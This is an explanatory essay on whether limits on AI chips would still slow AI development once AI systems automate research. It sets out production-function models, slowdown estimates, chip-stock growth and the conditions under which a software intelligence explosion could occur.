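# Would Limits on AI Chips Still Slow AI Development If Research Were Automated?

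## AI chips, chip controls and automated research

Compute is the computing power that developers use to build and run artificial intelligence (AI). Engineers measure it in operations, the additions and multiplications a processor performs, or more loosely in chips. Most of it comes from AI chips, processors for AI work such as Nvidia's H100 or Huawei's Ascend, which companies install by the thousand in data centres. Only a few firms can make these chips, and the United States has used that fact since 2022 to restrict what China can buy, hoping to keep American AI ahead.

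AI companies are handing more of their research to AI systems, and some of the largest openly aim to build AI that develops its successors without human involvement. Governments designed the chip controls when people still did the research. Researchers disagree about whether limits on chips would slow AI development as much once AI systems did the research. Their disagreement starts with how AI companies use their chips.

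### What an AI company does with its chips

The most familiar use of compute is training. A modern AI model is a network of billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and training sets those numbers by running enormous amounts of text and other data through the network. Sastry, Heim and colleagues call training the most compute-intensive part of development in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The compute used to train a model is called its training compute.

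Before a company commits months of chip time to a final training run, its researchers test ideas on smaller models, such as a new network design or a different mix of data. The computing power used for these tests is called experiment compute. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, counts the ability to run such experiments among the main advantages of a country with many chips, because the experiments produce more efficient methods.

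Running a finished model, which engineers call inference, also takes compute. A chatbot, for example, uses chips each time it answers a customer. A company can also use its models for its own research, where they write code, launch training runs and read the results. Compute used this way is research inference. It was negligible a few years ago, but automating research would increase it more directly than any other use of compute.

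AI companies use the same stock of chips for research and for serving customers. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. In ten interviews, limited compute came up as a reason for companies to keep their best research models to themselves, since serving them to the public would leave fewer chips for research. One participant guessed that $100,000 of compute might be worth $1 million of researchers' pay. But participants also pointed out, in ten interviews, that companies need revenue and investors, and so have to sell what they build. A company that lost a tenth of its chips might therefore serve fewer customers, for as long as it could afford to, rather than cut its research by a tenth.

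### Who makes the chips

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the world's AI chips. AMD is its closest American rival, and Google and Amazon design chips for their own data centres. Huawei is the leading Chinese designer.

Nvidia owns no chip factories. It sends its designs to the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which makes most of the leading AI chips. Outside China, only Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States also attempt manufacturing at a similar level. Huawei relies mainly on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. The factories depend on lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only company that sells EUV machines.

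The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, without which it would spend much of its time waiting for data. This memory consists of stacks of chips that sit right beside the processor in the same package. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make almost all of it.

A chokepoint is a stage of chip production controlled by so few firms or countries that they can deny it to others. EUV lithography is the clearest case. A new factory takes years to build, so chip output cannot rise quickly when buyers offer more money. Chokepoints are also slow to replace, because a country cut off from ASML or TSMC has to reproduce decades of specialised engineering.

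### Why governments reach for chips

Sastry and colleagues made the standard case for governing AI through compute in February 2024. They argue that AI development has three technical inputs: data, algorithms and compute. Anyone can copy data or an algorithm at almost no cost, and one person's use of it doesn't limit anyone else's. Chips are physical objects, and Sastry and colleagues argue that four properties make them feasible to control.

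- **Detectable.** Large-scale AI work needs thousands of specialised chips in big data centres that draw a great deal of power, which makes it hard to hide.
- **Excludable.** A supplier can refuse to hand over a chip. Nobody can do the same with an idea that has already spread.
- **Quantifiable.** Officials can measure computing power, require companies to report it, and check the reports.
- **Concentrated.** A small number of firms dominate chip design, EUV lithography and fabrication.

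Sastry and colleagues argue that a government could use these properties to see who is building powerful AI, shift resources between developers or uses, and enforce rules.

All four properties belong to the hardware and its makers, and automating research would not by itself remove any of them. A data centre running AI researchers is no easier to hide than one running chatbots. But the argument also depends on the most capable AI needing a great deal of compute, and automated research could affect whether it does. Sastry and colleagues themselves list algorithmic progress among the things that could undermine compute governance.

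That pressure existed well before AI did much research. Egan estimates that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability halves every eight months. Followers can also save compute by distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its R1 model a little more than four months after OpenAI's o1 and roughly matched its performance, with far less compute than comparable Western models. Egan replies that repeating a known advance takes fewer resources than making a new one, and that each advance at the frontier (the level of the most capable models) still takes much more compute than the last. She also notes that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said his company's problem was the bans on advanced chips, not money.

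### How far the automation of research has come

Automated AI research is AI research in which AI systems do the work of human researchers. It is fully automated when they do all of it. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses "automated" more broadly, for any use of AI that speeds up the work. By that standard, every leading company's research has been automated for some time. The paper divides the necessary skills into software engineering, which covers writing the code for experiments and training runs, and research taste, which is the ability to choose which experiments are worth running.

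AI could be much more than a helpful tool and still fall short of fully automating research. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes one such stage, the "Automated Coder", as an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The company would still need people to decide what the code was for.

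Fist and colleagues report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set a target in October 2025 of building a "true automated researcher" by March 2028. In January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI might be only one to two years from building its next generation on its own. Both men have products to sell, so the measurements matter more than their hopes.

The best-known measurements are in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's evidence on 20 November 2026. Models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person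 about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*). The models still do worse than people on work that calls for judgement and has no checkable answer.

Everyday research inside a company seems harder for AI agents (AI systems that carry out many steps unaided) than the benchmark. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks its agents completed on their own rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. They completed 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs but only 25% in writing the code that serves models to users. Taken at face value, these results mean that the agents succeed about half the time on tasks that are a few hours long, far short of a week. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from this and similar data from Google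 that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overstate what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is growing. He has a point about the current level of ability, but that ability is clearly rising, since OpenAI's own figure doubled in seven months.

Anthropic's figures have risen even faster. Inc. Russia (2026) reported on a letter of 30 November from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, to the British prime minister. According to the letter, Anthropic's Claude models did most of the work in 26% of the company's research tasks in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic had not yet recorded a fully autonomous process for developing a new model.

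The best evidence on whether all this speeds up AI progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been climbing since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026).

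That is only limited support for the view that software can outrun hardware, because training is only one of the uses of a company's chips. A company could keep its training runs on their old trend and still use far more chips for experiments and AI researchers. Outsiders also have little chance of checking, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduced, he noted METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

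Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its forecasts much earlier. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts when a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will arrive, which is roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. All the forecasters now think this will probably happen in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, even the most bullish of them gave only a 50% chance of it happening before 2029. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. METR's report was their biggest single piece of evidence, so its redactions also limit how fully readers can check the forecast.

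### What automation could change, and for whom

Automating research might weaken limits on chips because better software can substitute for hardware. If automated researchers find better methods faster, algorithmic efficiency (how little training compute a given capability needs) will also rise faster, and a country with a fixed stock of chips will get more out of it every month. But automation might also strengthen the limits, because automated researchers, unlike human ones, need chips to think. OpenAI envisages hundreds of thousands of automated research "interns", according to Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*. In September 2026, the agents that OpenAI's researchers used would already have cost, at the prices customers pay, about twice what the researchers themselves were paid before share awards, Inc. Russia reported, citing the British letter. A shortage of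 chips would then reduce both the number of automated researchers and the experiments they could run.

Which effect matters more may depend on what a government wants from the limits, because "constrain" can mean three things. The simplest aim is to slow AI development in the country that cannot buy the chips. The limits achieve this if that country's AI improves more slowly than it would have with more chips, regardless of what happens elsewhere.

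Preserving one country's lead over another is a different aim, and automation makes that lead hard to define. Suppose a country has an eighth of the leader's training compute and learns of every new algorithm as soon as the leader does. At Egan's rate, the compute needed to train a model of a given quality halves every eight months, so the country must wait three halvings, or two years, to match the leader's current best model. If automated research cut the halving time to two months, the wait would fall to six months, though the gap in chips would be as wide as before. The lead would be shorter in months, but if AI were also advancing four times as fast, the leader would get as far ahead in six months as it once did in two years. This calculation fails if the leader keeps its algorithms secret, because the follower must then find the improvements itself with an eighth of the chips.

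The remaining aim is to slow the leading developers. Sastry and colleagues list changing the overall pace of AI progress as a possible use of compute governance. According to Fist and colleagues, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to help develop the means to pace automated AI development. Export controls on China do not serve this aim and may work against it, because when factories cannot quickly raise output, American companies can buy the chips that China does not get.

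## What losing chips does to research done by AI

AI research needs thinking and experiments, and once it is fully automated, both will run on chips. To estimate how much a loss of chips would reduce research output, economists use a production function, a formula that calculates the quantity of output from the quantities of inputs.

### Thinking and experiments

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply two standard forms to AI research. The simpler one is called Cobb-Douglas:

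F = E^γ × L^(1 − γ)

F is research effort, E is experiment compute, and L is cognitive labour, or the amount of thinking. The exponent γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much experiments matter. With γ at 0.5, a company that doubles only its experiment compute gets 1.4 times the research effort (2^0.5). A company that doubles both inputs gets twice the research effort, a property economists call constant returns to scale.

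Cobb-Douglas implies that enough thinking can make up for any shortage of experiments, which may be too generous. Researchers with few chips can choose their experiments more carefully and run them on smaller models, but sceptics reply that someone eventually has to test the ideas at scale. A more general form, with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES), leaves room for both views:

F = [γE^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

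The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, gives left and right shoes as an example of complements and butter and margarine as an example of substitutes. With complements, more of one is nearly useless without more of the other. Thinking and experiments are complements if σ is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1. At exactly 1, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas.

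The elasticity matters a lot when only one input grows. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a case where ρ is −0.2, so σ is about 0.83. In that case, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers working with today's chips would make software progress only about 30 times faster.

Whitfill and Wu model the speed at which research effort improves algorithms as θ × A^φ × F^λ, where θ is a scaling factor, A is the quality of the algorithms so far, F is research effort, and φ captures whether ideas get harder to find. The exponent λ captures the parallelisation penalty, which is the loss from adding more researchers side by side. If λ is 0.5, a company needs four times the research effort to improve its algorithms twice as fast.

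### Greenblatt's estimate

In *Archimedes's Shortform* (2025), the forum user Archimedes suggested that export controls might be speeding up AI worldwide, because Chinese companies short of chips would work harder on efficiency. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that a shortage of chips would substantially slow work on algorithms, and tried to estimate by how much.

Greenblatt started with human researchers, keeping their number and quality fixed, and used a Cobb-Douglas function with an exponent of 0.5 on compute. If a company loses four-fifths of its chips, its algorithmic progress slows by a factor of 5^0.5, or about 2.2. Survey answers collected for *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, imply an exponent of 0.43, which gives a slowdown of 2.0 times. Greenblatt settled on "maybe 2x".

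With full automation, the same company also loses four-fifths of its researchers. Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, imagine a company with 10 million H100s that uses a fifth of them to run 200,000 AI researchers, each 50 times as fast as a person. With 2 million H100s, it could run only 40,000, though each would be as fast and clever as before. A research team suffers less from having fewer members than from having slower ones, so Greenblatt applied a second exponent of 0.5 to the number of researchers. Thinking then contributes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to the total exponent and experiments contribute 0.5, so progress becomes about 3.3 (5^0.75) times slower. He rounded this up to 3.5 because he expects experiments to matter more once research is automated and thinks a chip shortage might also make the AI researchers somewhat slower or worse.

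All of these exponents are guesses. According to Kwa, by July 2026 Greenblatt was using 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, which would make the automated slowdown 3.2 with the same penalty for parallel work. The penalty is even less certain. Greenblatt and Lifland use an exponent of about 0.7 when a workforce grows from 800 to 4,000, and 0.3 when it grows from 4,000 to 200,000. For a fivefold cut, those values give slowdowns of 3.9 and 2.8. The estimated slowdown therefore varies less than the uncertainty in the exponents might suggest, but only if Cobb-Douglas is roughly the right form.

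### Why the elasticity drops out

A more general result follows from Whitfill and Wu's formulas, although they do not derive it themselves. They calculate the number of AI researchers as A × K/c, where K is research inference and c is the compute it takes to run one researcher. Suppose AI does all the research and a company loses chips until it has one nth of its old stock. If it cuts experiments and research inference in proportion, E becomes E/n and L becomes L/n. The factor 1/n then comes out of the brackets:

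[γ(E/n)^ρ + (1 − γ)(L/n)^ρ]^(1/ρ) = F/n

Research effort falls n-fold, whatever the elasticity σ is. The company can't reduce the loss by moving chips between experiments and thinking, because the best split hasn't changed. With human researchers, only E falls, and the loss depends heavily on σ. The table shows the factor by which research effort falls after a fivefold cut in chips, if both inputs start out equally important.

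| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Human researchers | Full automation |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 2.2 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 5.0 |
| Very large | 1.7 | 5.0 |

This is useful because nobody has established the value of σ. Whitfill and Wu's data suggest easy substitution in one version of their model and almost none in another. The dispute matters much less for how a chip cut affects fully automated research than for Forethought's question of how far AI labour can speed up research with a fixed supply of chips.

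With a parallelisation penalty, the elasticity σ can affect how much progress slows, depending on what the penalty applies to. Whitfill and Wu apply it to research effort as a whole, in which case an n-fold cut in chips slows progress by a factor of n^λ, whatever the value of σ. Greenblatt applies it only to thinking, in which case a fivefold cut slows progress by a factor of 3.1 to 5, depending on σ. His figure of 3.3 is near the bottom of that range.

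Losing chips can do much less damage to the thinking part of research before full automation than after it. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, divides research into tasks, only some of which AI can do. He covers only the chips that run AI researchers and leaves a full account of inference, experiments and training to future work. His formula, with his elasticity of 0.61 between tasks, can be applied to a company whose chips supply the thinking of 100 researchers for every human it employs. If AI can do half the tasks, losing four-fifths of those chips lowers research capacity by only about 13%, because human work was already the main limit. If AI can do 99% of the tasks, the same loss lowers capacity by almost 80%. By this calculation, automation makes research more vulnerable to chip limits mostly in its late stages, when people have little left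 to do.

### From slower research to a lead

Suppose two developers begin fully automated research with the same algorithms, and neither copies the other. In the formulas, the stock of chips multiplies the speed of progress at every level of algorithm quality. The developer with fewer chips therefore goes through the same levels as the leader, but more slowly, even if progress accelerates.

At Greenblatt's exponent of 0.75, a rival with a tenth of the chips takes 10^0.75, or 5.6, times as long to reach a given level of algorithms. If the leader needs 12 months, the rival needs 67 and trails by about 55. If the leader needs only 2 months, the rival needs 11 and trails by about 9. The lead is again shorter in months, but in either case the leader has time for more than four further advances of the same size before the rival reaches that level, if it keeps up its pace. A government that wants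 time to prepare its defences should care about the months, while one that wants an advantage in a conflict might care more about the advances.

The rival also has less training compute, so its models would be less capable even if its algorithms were as good. Capability depends roughly on algorithmic efficiency multiplied by training compute. With a tenth of the training compute, the rival needs algorithms ten times as efficient as the leader's to build an equally capable model. If the leader's efficiency grows tenfold every 12 months, the rival takes 67 months to make its first tenfold gain, and its models are then only as good as the leader's were at the start. It needs a second tenfold gain to match what the leader had after a year, so its models trail by 123 months, compared with 55 months for its algorithms alone.

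Even 123 months may be an underestimate, because the calculation treats the rival's weaker models as equally good researchers. Tadepalli finds it implausible that any number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If the same is true of AI models, the rival could not make up for having weaker models by running more copies of them, and it has fewer chips to run them on anyway.

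### The stock of chips and the flow of new ones

Export controls block new chips, but a company can still use all the chips it already has for research. A ban therefore takes time to work, and how long depends on how fast everyone else's stock of chips is growing.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that the computing capacity of the world's AI chips has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. At that rate, about 70% of all capacity is less than a year old. If a rival had as many chips as the leader until a ban cut off its supply completely one year before research became fully automated, it would start automated research with 30% of the leader's chips and work about 2.4 times more slowly (3.3^0.75). If the ban came two years before, the rival would have 9% of the leader's chips and be about 6 times slower.

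Growth in computing capacity has slowed somewhat. Epoch AI found that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 times in 2023, and its *AI chips* puts the latest annual growth in computing capacity at 2.6 times. That rate would lower the slowdowns to 2.0 times after one year and 4.2 times after two. But *AI chips* also reports that capacity for running AI agents, which depends on memory and communication between chips as well as raw speed, grew 4.6 times over the year. If thinking depends on agent capacity and experiments on ordinary capacity, the slowdowns return to 2.4 and 5.6. The cut-off rival also has to keep up with the leading company rather than the world average, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew around 4 times a year. At that pace, the rival would be 2.8 times slower after one year and 8 times slower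 after two.

A government can't wait for research to be automated before it imposes chip controls. In its November 2026 update, which brought its earlier dates forward, the AI Futures Project forecast that superhuman AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. If that is right, a ban imposed in December 2026 would have at most about a year to work before then. Some chips also get past real controls, and China makes some of its own, so its stock would keep growing.

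A partial shortage delays the rival less when chip stocks are growing than when they are fixed, as in the earlier example. If both sides' stocks grew 3.3-fold a year and the rival always had a tenth as many chips as the leader, it would trail by about 18 months instead of 55 on work that takes the leader a year. On work that takes the leader two months, it would trail by about 7 months instead of 9. The delay is shorter because the rival's stock keeps growing while it repeats the leader's work.

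### Does an advantage in chips compound?

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published in May, argues that chips will matter more as AI takes over research. More chips allow more experiments, the experiments turn up better algorithms, and better algorithms make every chip more useful. Anthropic expects this cycle to strengthen as AI models do more of the research, so that "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage" and then into a lasting lead. It thinks the United States and its allies may be able to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if governments tighten controls on chips and curb distillation. Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies that the controls restrain, so its argument needs checking.

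The production function supports the first half of the argument. A developer with more chips finds better algorithms sooner. This effect is larger when the researchers are automated, because Greenblatt's exponent rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

Saying that the lead "compounds" is a stronger claim than saying that the leader stays ahead. Suppose both sides' chip stocks stay fixed. If ideas get harder to find so quickly that the percentage growth of algorithmic efficiency keeps falling, the ratio of the leader's efficiency to the rival's eventually levels off, though the leader stays ahead. The ratio keeps growing only if efficiency grows at a steady or rising percentage rate, and researchers disagree about whether it could on a fixed stock of chips. The lead may also shrink, because software may have a maximum possible efficiency. If so, the leader will slow down as it approaches that limit, and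 the rival will close the gap in algorithms, though not the gap in chips.

Anthropic's figure of 12 to 24 months is possible but depends on the speed of research. Anthropic cites an estimate that tighter controls would give America about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. With an exponent of 0.75 and fixed stocks, a rival with an eleventh of the chips takes about 6 times as long to make the same progress. For the lead in algorithms to be 12 to 24 months, the leader must therefore have taken 2.4 to 4.8 months to make that progress. If automated research lets the leader do it in less than 2.4 months, the lead will last less than a year, even with the controls that Anthropic wants.

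A developer with algorithms ten times as efficient can train the same model with a tenth of the compute. This is substitution in the ordinary sense, so Anthropic overstates its case when it says that better algorithms are a multiplier of compute and "not a substitute" for it. Its claim that finding such algorithms takes a lot of compute is more defensible.

### What would break the model

The long lags all assume that the rival discovers everything for itself. If it stole the leader's model weights, it could run the same AI researchers without training them, though with a tenth of the chips it could run only a tenth as many. If it stole the weights and the research methods two months before the leader finished its 12 months of work, the rival would need about 11 months to complete the rest and would trail by about 9 months instead of 55. A later theft would shorten the lag further, and a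 rival that could steal repeatedly would need to do little research of its own.

Ordinary copying could have a similar effect. The AI Futures Project argues that algorithmic secrets leak easily, because rivals can learn from published papers, from talking to a model and from hiring each other's researchers. If every improvement reached a rival after six months, the rival would never be more than six months behind in algorithms, however few chips it had. A shortage of chips would still limit how large a model it could train and how many copies it could run. Anthropic says that Chinese companies have already stayed close through distillation, smuggled chips and data centres abroad. Automation might stop secrets from leaking through departing researchers, however. Trammell (2026) notes in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that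 AIs doing research would presumably not leave to start a competitor.

Trammell, who heads economics at Epoch AI, objects to the formulas themselves because they imply that enough researchers could make progress as fast as anyone likes. But no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements in sequence. He proposes that current tools put a ceiling on how much research effort a developer can use at once. If the leader had twice as many chips as it could use, it could lose half of them without slowing down, and a rival at the same ceiling would keep pace. Better tools for coordinating AI agents would raise the ceiling, and the leader might build them first. Trammell suggests measuring the effect by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed period, but says that hardly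 anyone has studied it.

AI companies might also change what they research. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) raises the possibility that developers with vast amounts of AI labour would turn to ideas that need more thinking and fewer experiments. They would still need chips, because the thinking runs on chips too. But the parallelisation penalty affects thinking more, so losing some of it slows progress less. If experiments had an exponent of 0.2 and thinking 0.8, with Greenblatt's penalty unchanged, a fivefold cut in chips would slow progress by a factor of 2.6 instead of 3.3.

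Data could matter more than either input. If progress depended on data from outside the company, such as records of how customers use its models, two developers might wait equally long for it, and the gap in their speed would be smaller than the gap in their chips. Greenblatt agrees that this would reduce the slowdown, but doubts the reduction would be large, because a company with more chips can serve more users and run more AI systems to collect data. The AI Futures Project doesn't model data separately and assumes that it improves in step with algorithms.

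The n in these calculations is the ratio between two research projects, which can be very different from the ratio between two countries. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, America has five times as many advanced chips as China, but they are spread among many companies. China pools most of its chips in a single project with 10% of the world's compute, while the leading American project has 15–20%, only 1.5 to 2 times as much. At an exponent of 0.75, the Chinese project does research 1.4 to 1.7 times more slowly than the American one. A fivefold gap between the projects would make it 3.3 times slower.

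## Whether AI could keep improving fast on a fixed stock of chips

A developer that can get no more chips can still improve its software. Once AI does the research, better software also means more research, and some researchers think this loop could produce years of AI progress in months on the chips a company already owns. They call this accelerating progress from software alone a software intelligence explosion. This possibility is the strongest reason to doubt that chips would stay decisive, because chip controls limit only hardware.

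### The loop

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces the idea of self-improving machines to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. In the current version, the machines improve their algorithms. Suppose a company has fully automated its research, and its AI researchers find a way to halve the compute each of them needs. The same chips can then run twice as many researchers. The larger workforce finds the next improvement sooner if the extra researchers more than make up for it being harder to find.

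*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that if AI reached expert level at about today's running costs, one leading company's present chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. This AI workforce would grow even without new chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) estimates that efficiency doubles about every six months, both for training language models and for running them. Even if that pace never increased, the same chips would run a hundred times as many AI researchers after a little over three years.

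### When the loop speeds up

A growing workforce doesn't guarantee faster progress. In Whitfill and Wu's formula, the quality of algorithms, A, improves at a speed of θ × A^φ × F^λ. If φ is 1, a constant research effort F improves algorithms by a steady percentage each year. If φ is below 1, ideas are getting harder to find, and the percentage falls unless effort rises. The parallelisation penalty, λ, determines how much a rise in effort helps.

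If the stock of chips is fixed, the amount of thinking grows in proportion to A, but experiment compute doesn't grow. How much of the extra thinking turns into research effort depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. Whitfill and Wu derive a separate condition for explosive growth for each case of σ.

If σ is below 1, the fixed supply of experiments eventually caps research effort, however many AI researchers there are. Growth is then explosive only if φ is above 1, so that ideas get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then also cause explosive growth. If σ is exactly 1, more thinking always helps, but its effect is scaled by its weight in research, 1 − γ, so the condition for explosive growth is φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1. If σ is above 1, thinking can replace experiments and eventually accounts for nearly all research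 effort, so the weight drops out and the condition is φ + λ > 1.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, uses central values equivalent to a φ of 0.75, a λ of 0.6 and a γ of 0.5. The table applies all three conditions to those values.

| Elasticity (σ) | Condition for an explosion | Result | Time for each doubling of efficiency, in the long run |
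|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | φ > 1 | 0.75: no | 19% longer than the last |
| Exactly 1 | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 | 1.05: yes | 3% shorter than the last |
| Above 1 | φ + λ > 1 | 1.35: yes | 22% shorter than the last |

The middle row, the case Forethought models, barely counts as an explosion. If each doubling takes 3% less time than the one before, progress becomes ten times faster only after about 66 doublings, or a gain of 20 powers of ten. Forethought guesses that software could improve by 6 to 16 powers of ten after full automation before reaching its limits. At these values, most of the speed would have to come from the initial jump in the number of researchers, and the feedback would add little.

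### How low the ceiling could be

The case below 1 is the most favourable to chip controls, and how favourable depends on the height of the ceiling. Suppose thinking and experiments have equal weight and ρ is −0.4, which corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.7. Research effort is then

F = [0.5 × E^(−0.4) + 0.5 × L^(−0.4)]^(−2.5)

If E, L and F all start at 1 and experiment compute stays fixed, a tenfold increase in thinking raises research effort to 2.4 times its starting level, and a thousandfold increase raises it to 4.9 times. As L grows without limit, L^(−0.4) approaches zero and effort approaches 0.5^(−2.5), or about 5.7. The speed of progress rises by even less if there is a parallelisation penalty.

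A company near that ceiling could double the ceiling to 11.3 by doubling its experiment compute, but no number of extra AI researchers would raise it. Whoever controlled the supply of chips would then largely control the pace of research.

The ceiling is very sensitive to the elasticity. According to Davidson's Forethought paper on compute bottlenecks, economists' estimates of ρ for other parts of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, which correspond to ceilings from about 2 to about 100.

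### Would experiments hold research back?

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett chose the value of −0.4 for *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, a 2025 Epoch AI article that calls a software explosion unlikely. They had no good estimate for AI research, so they looked at other industries, where inputs are commonly complements. They based the value on a study that put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in US manufacturing at 0.7. They concluded that, with that elasticity, an explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold.

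Davidson wasn't sure how they got this figure, but the formula gives something similar. With Forethought's φ and λ, and starting from the point where thinking and experiments matter equally, progress stops accelerating once algorithms are 2.3 times as efficient. Davidson thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, but even at −0.2, acceleration would stop after a 5.4-fold efficiency gain. Progress could stay fast for some time after that, but it would be slowing down.

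Davidson mainly objects that factories are a poor guide to an intelligence explosion. The estimates come from places where the ratio of workers to machines varies about twofold, while an explosion would increase the amount of thinking by many powers of ten. Factories also don't show what happens when workers become much smarter or think much faster. Economists who look at longer periods tend to find higher elasticities, perhaps because firms reorganise around whatever has become abundant. Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AIs might reorganise research in days or weeks.

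Ryan Greenblatt argues against the factory figure using AI's own history. He estimates that the compute available for experiments grew about 100-million-fold in the 13 years to 2025, while human research labour grew 1,000- to 10,000-fold. If the two were strong complements, extra chips should have become nearly useless and companies should have spent a shrinking share of their budgets on them, but that share hasn't shrunk. Davidson accepts this as an argument against a ceiling based on raw compute. He finds it weaker if progress depends on the number of experiments close in size to the largest training runs, because those runs have grown so much that companies can't do many more such experiments than before.

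The size of a useful experiment may matter more than the elasticity. When algorithms become twice as efficient, researchers can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. If those experiments are good enough, both inputs, and therefore research effort, grow in proportion to A, and the condition for an explosion becomes φ + λ > 1 regardless of the elasticity. But if researchers always need experiments near the size of the latest training run, better algorithms don't let them run more, because effective compute for experiments and for training grows by the same factor. Researchers could then run more experiments only by giving them a larger share of compute or by making training runs smaller.

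Davidson points out that the number of such near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past decade without algorithmic progress slowing. This is decent evidence that the number of these experiments is not a hard limit, though the supply of researchers and the total supply of chips were both growing quickly at the time and may have hidden the effect. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, but they may learn little from small experiments about what works at ever larger scales. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from a handful of changes that help more at larger scales, which a company that tested only small models could miss.

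Erdil and Barnett also argued that programmers had been automating parts of research for years without any dramatic acceleration. This argument is weaker now than it was in 2025, because METR has since found that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic, though Anthropic's stock of chips was also growing.

One reply to the sceptics doesn't help a developer that is short of chips. Greenblatt imagines an unlimited number of AIs doing a neural network's arithmetic in their heads, so that thinking replaces experiments entirely. Davidson uses this to show that there is no ceiling in principle, but the AIs would need far more chips to do the arithmetic than the experiment itself would.

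### Are the returns high enough?

Even without a ceiling, research must raise efficiency enough to sustain its own pace. Whether it does depends on r, the returns to research effort, which Whitfill and Wu write as λ/(1 − φ). If r is 1.5, efficiency doubles one and a half times each time cumulative research effort doubles. That is more than enough to double the automated workforce again, so progress accelerates. If r is below 1, each round of research adds too few automated researchers to keep up the pace.

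Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r for Epoch AI in 2025, using the number of published papers to measure research effort. Tadepalli lists their central estimates as 1.89 for language models and 1.26 for computer vision. An earlier study of computer chess found 0.83. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation, and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half.

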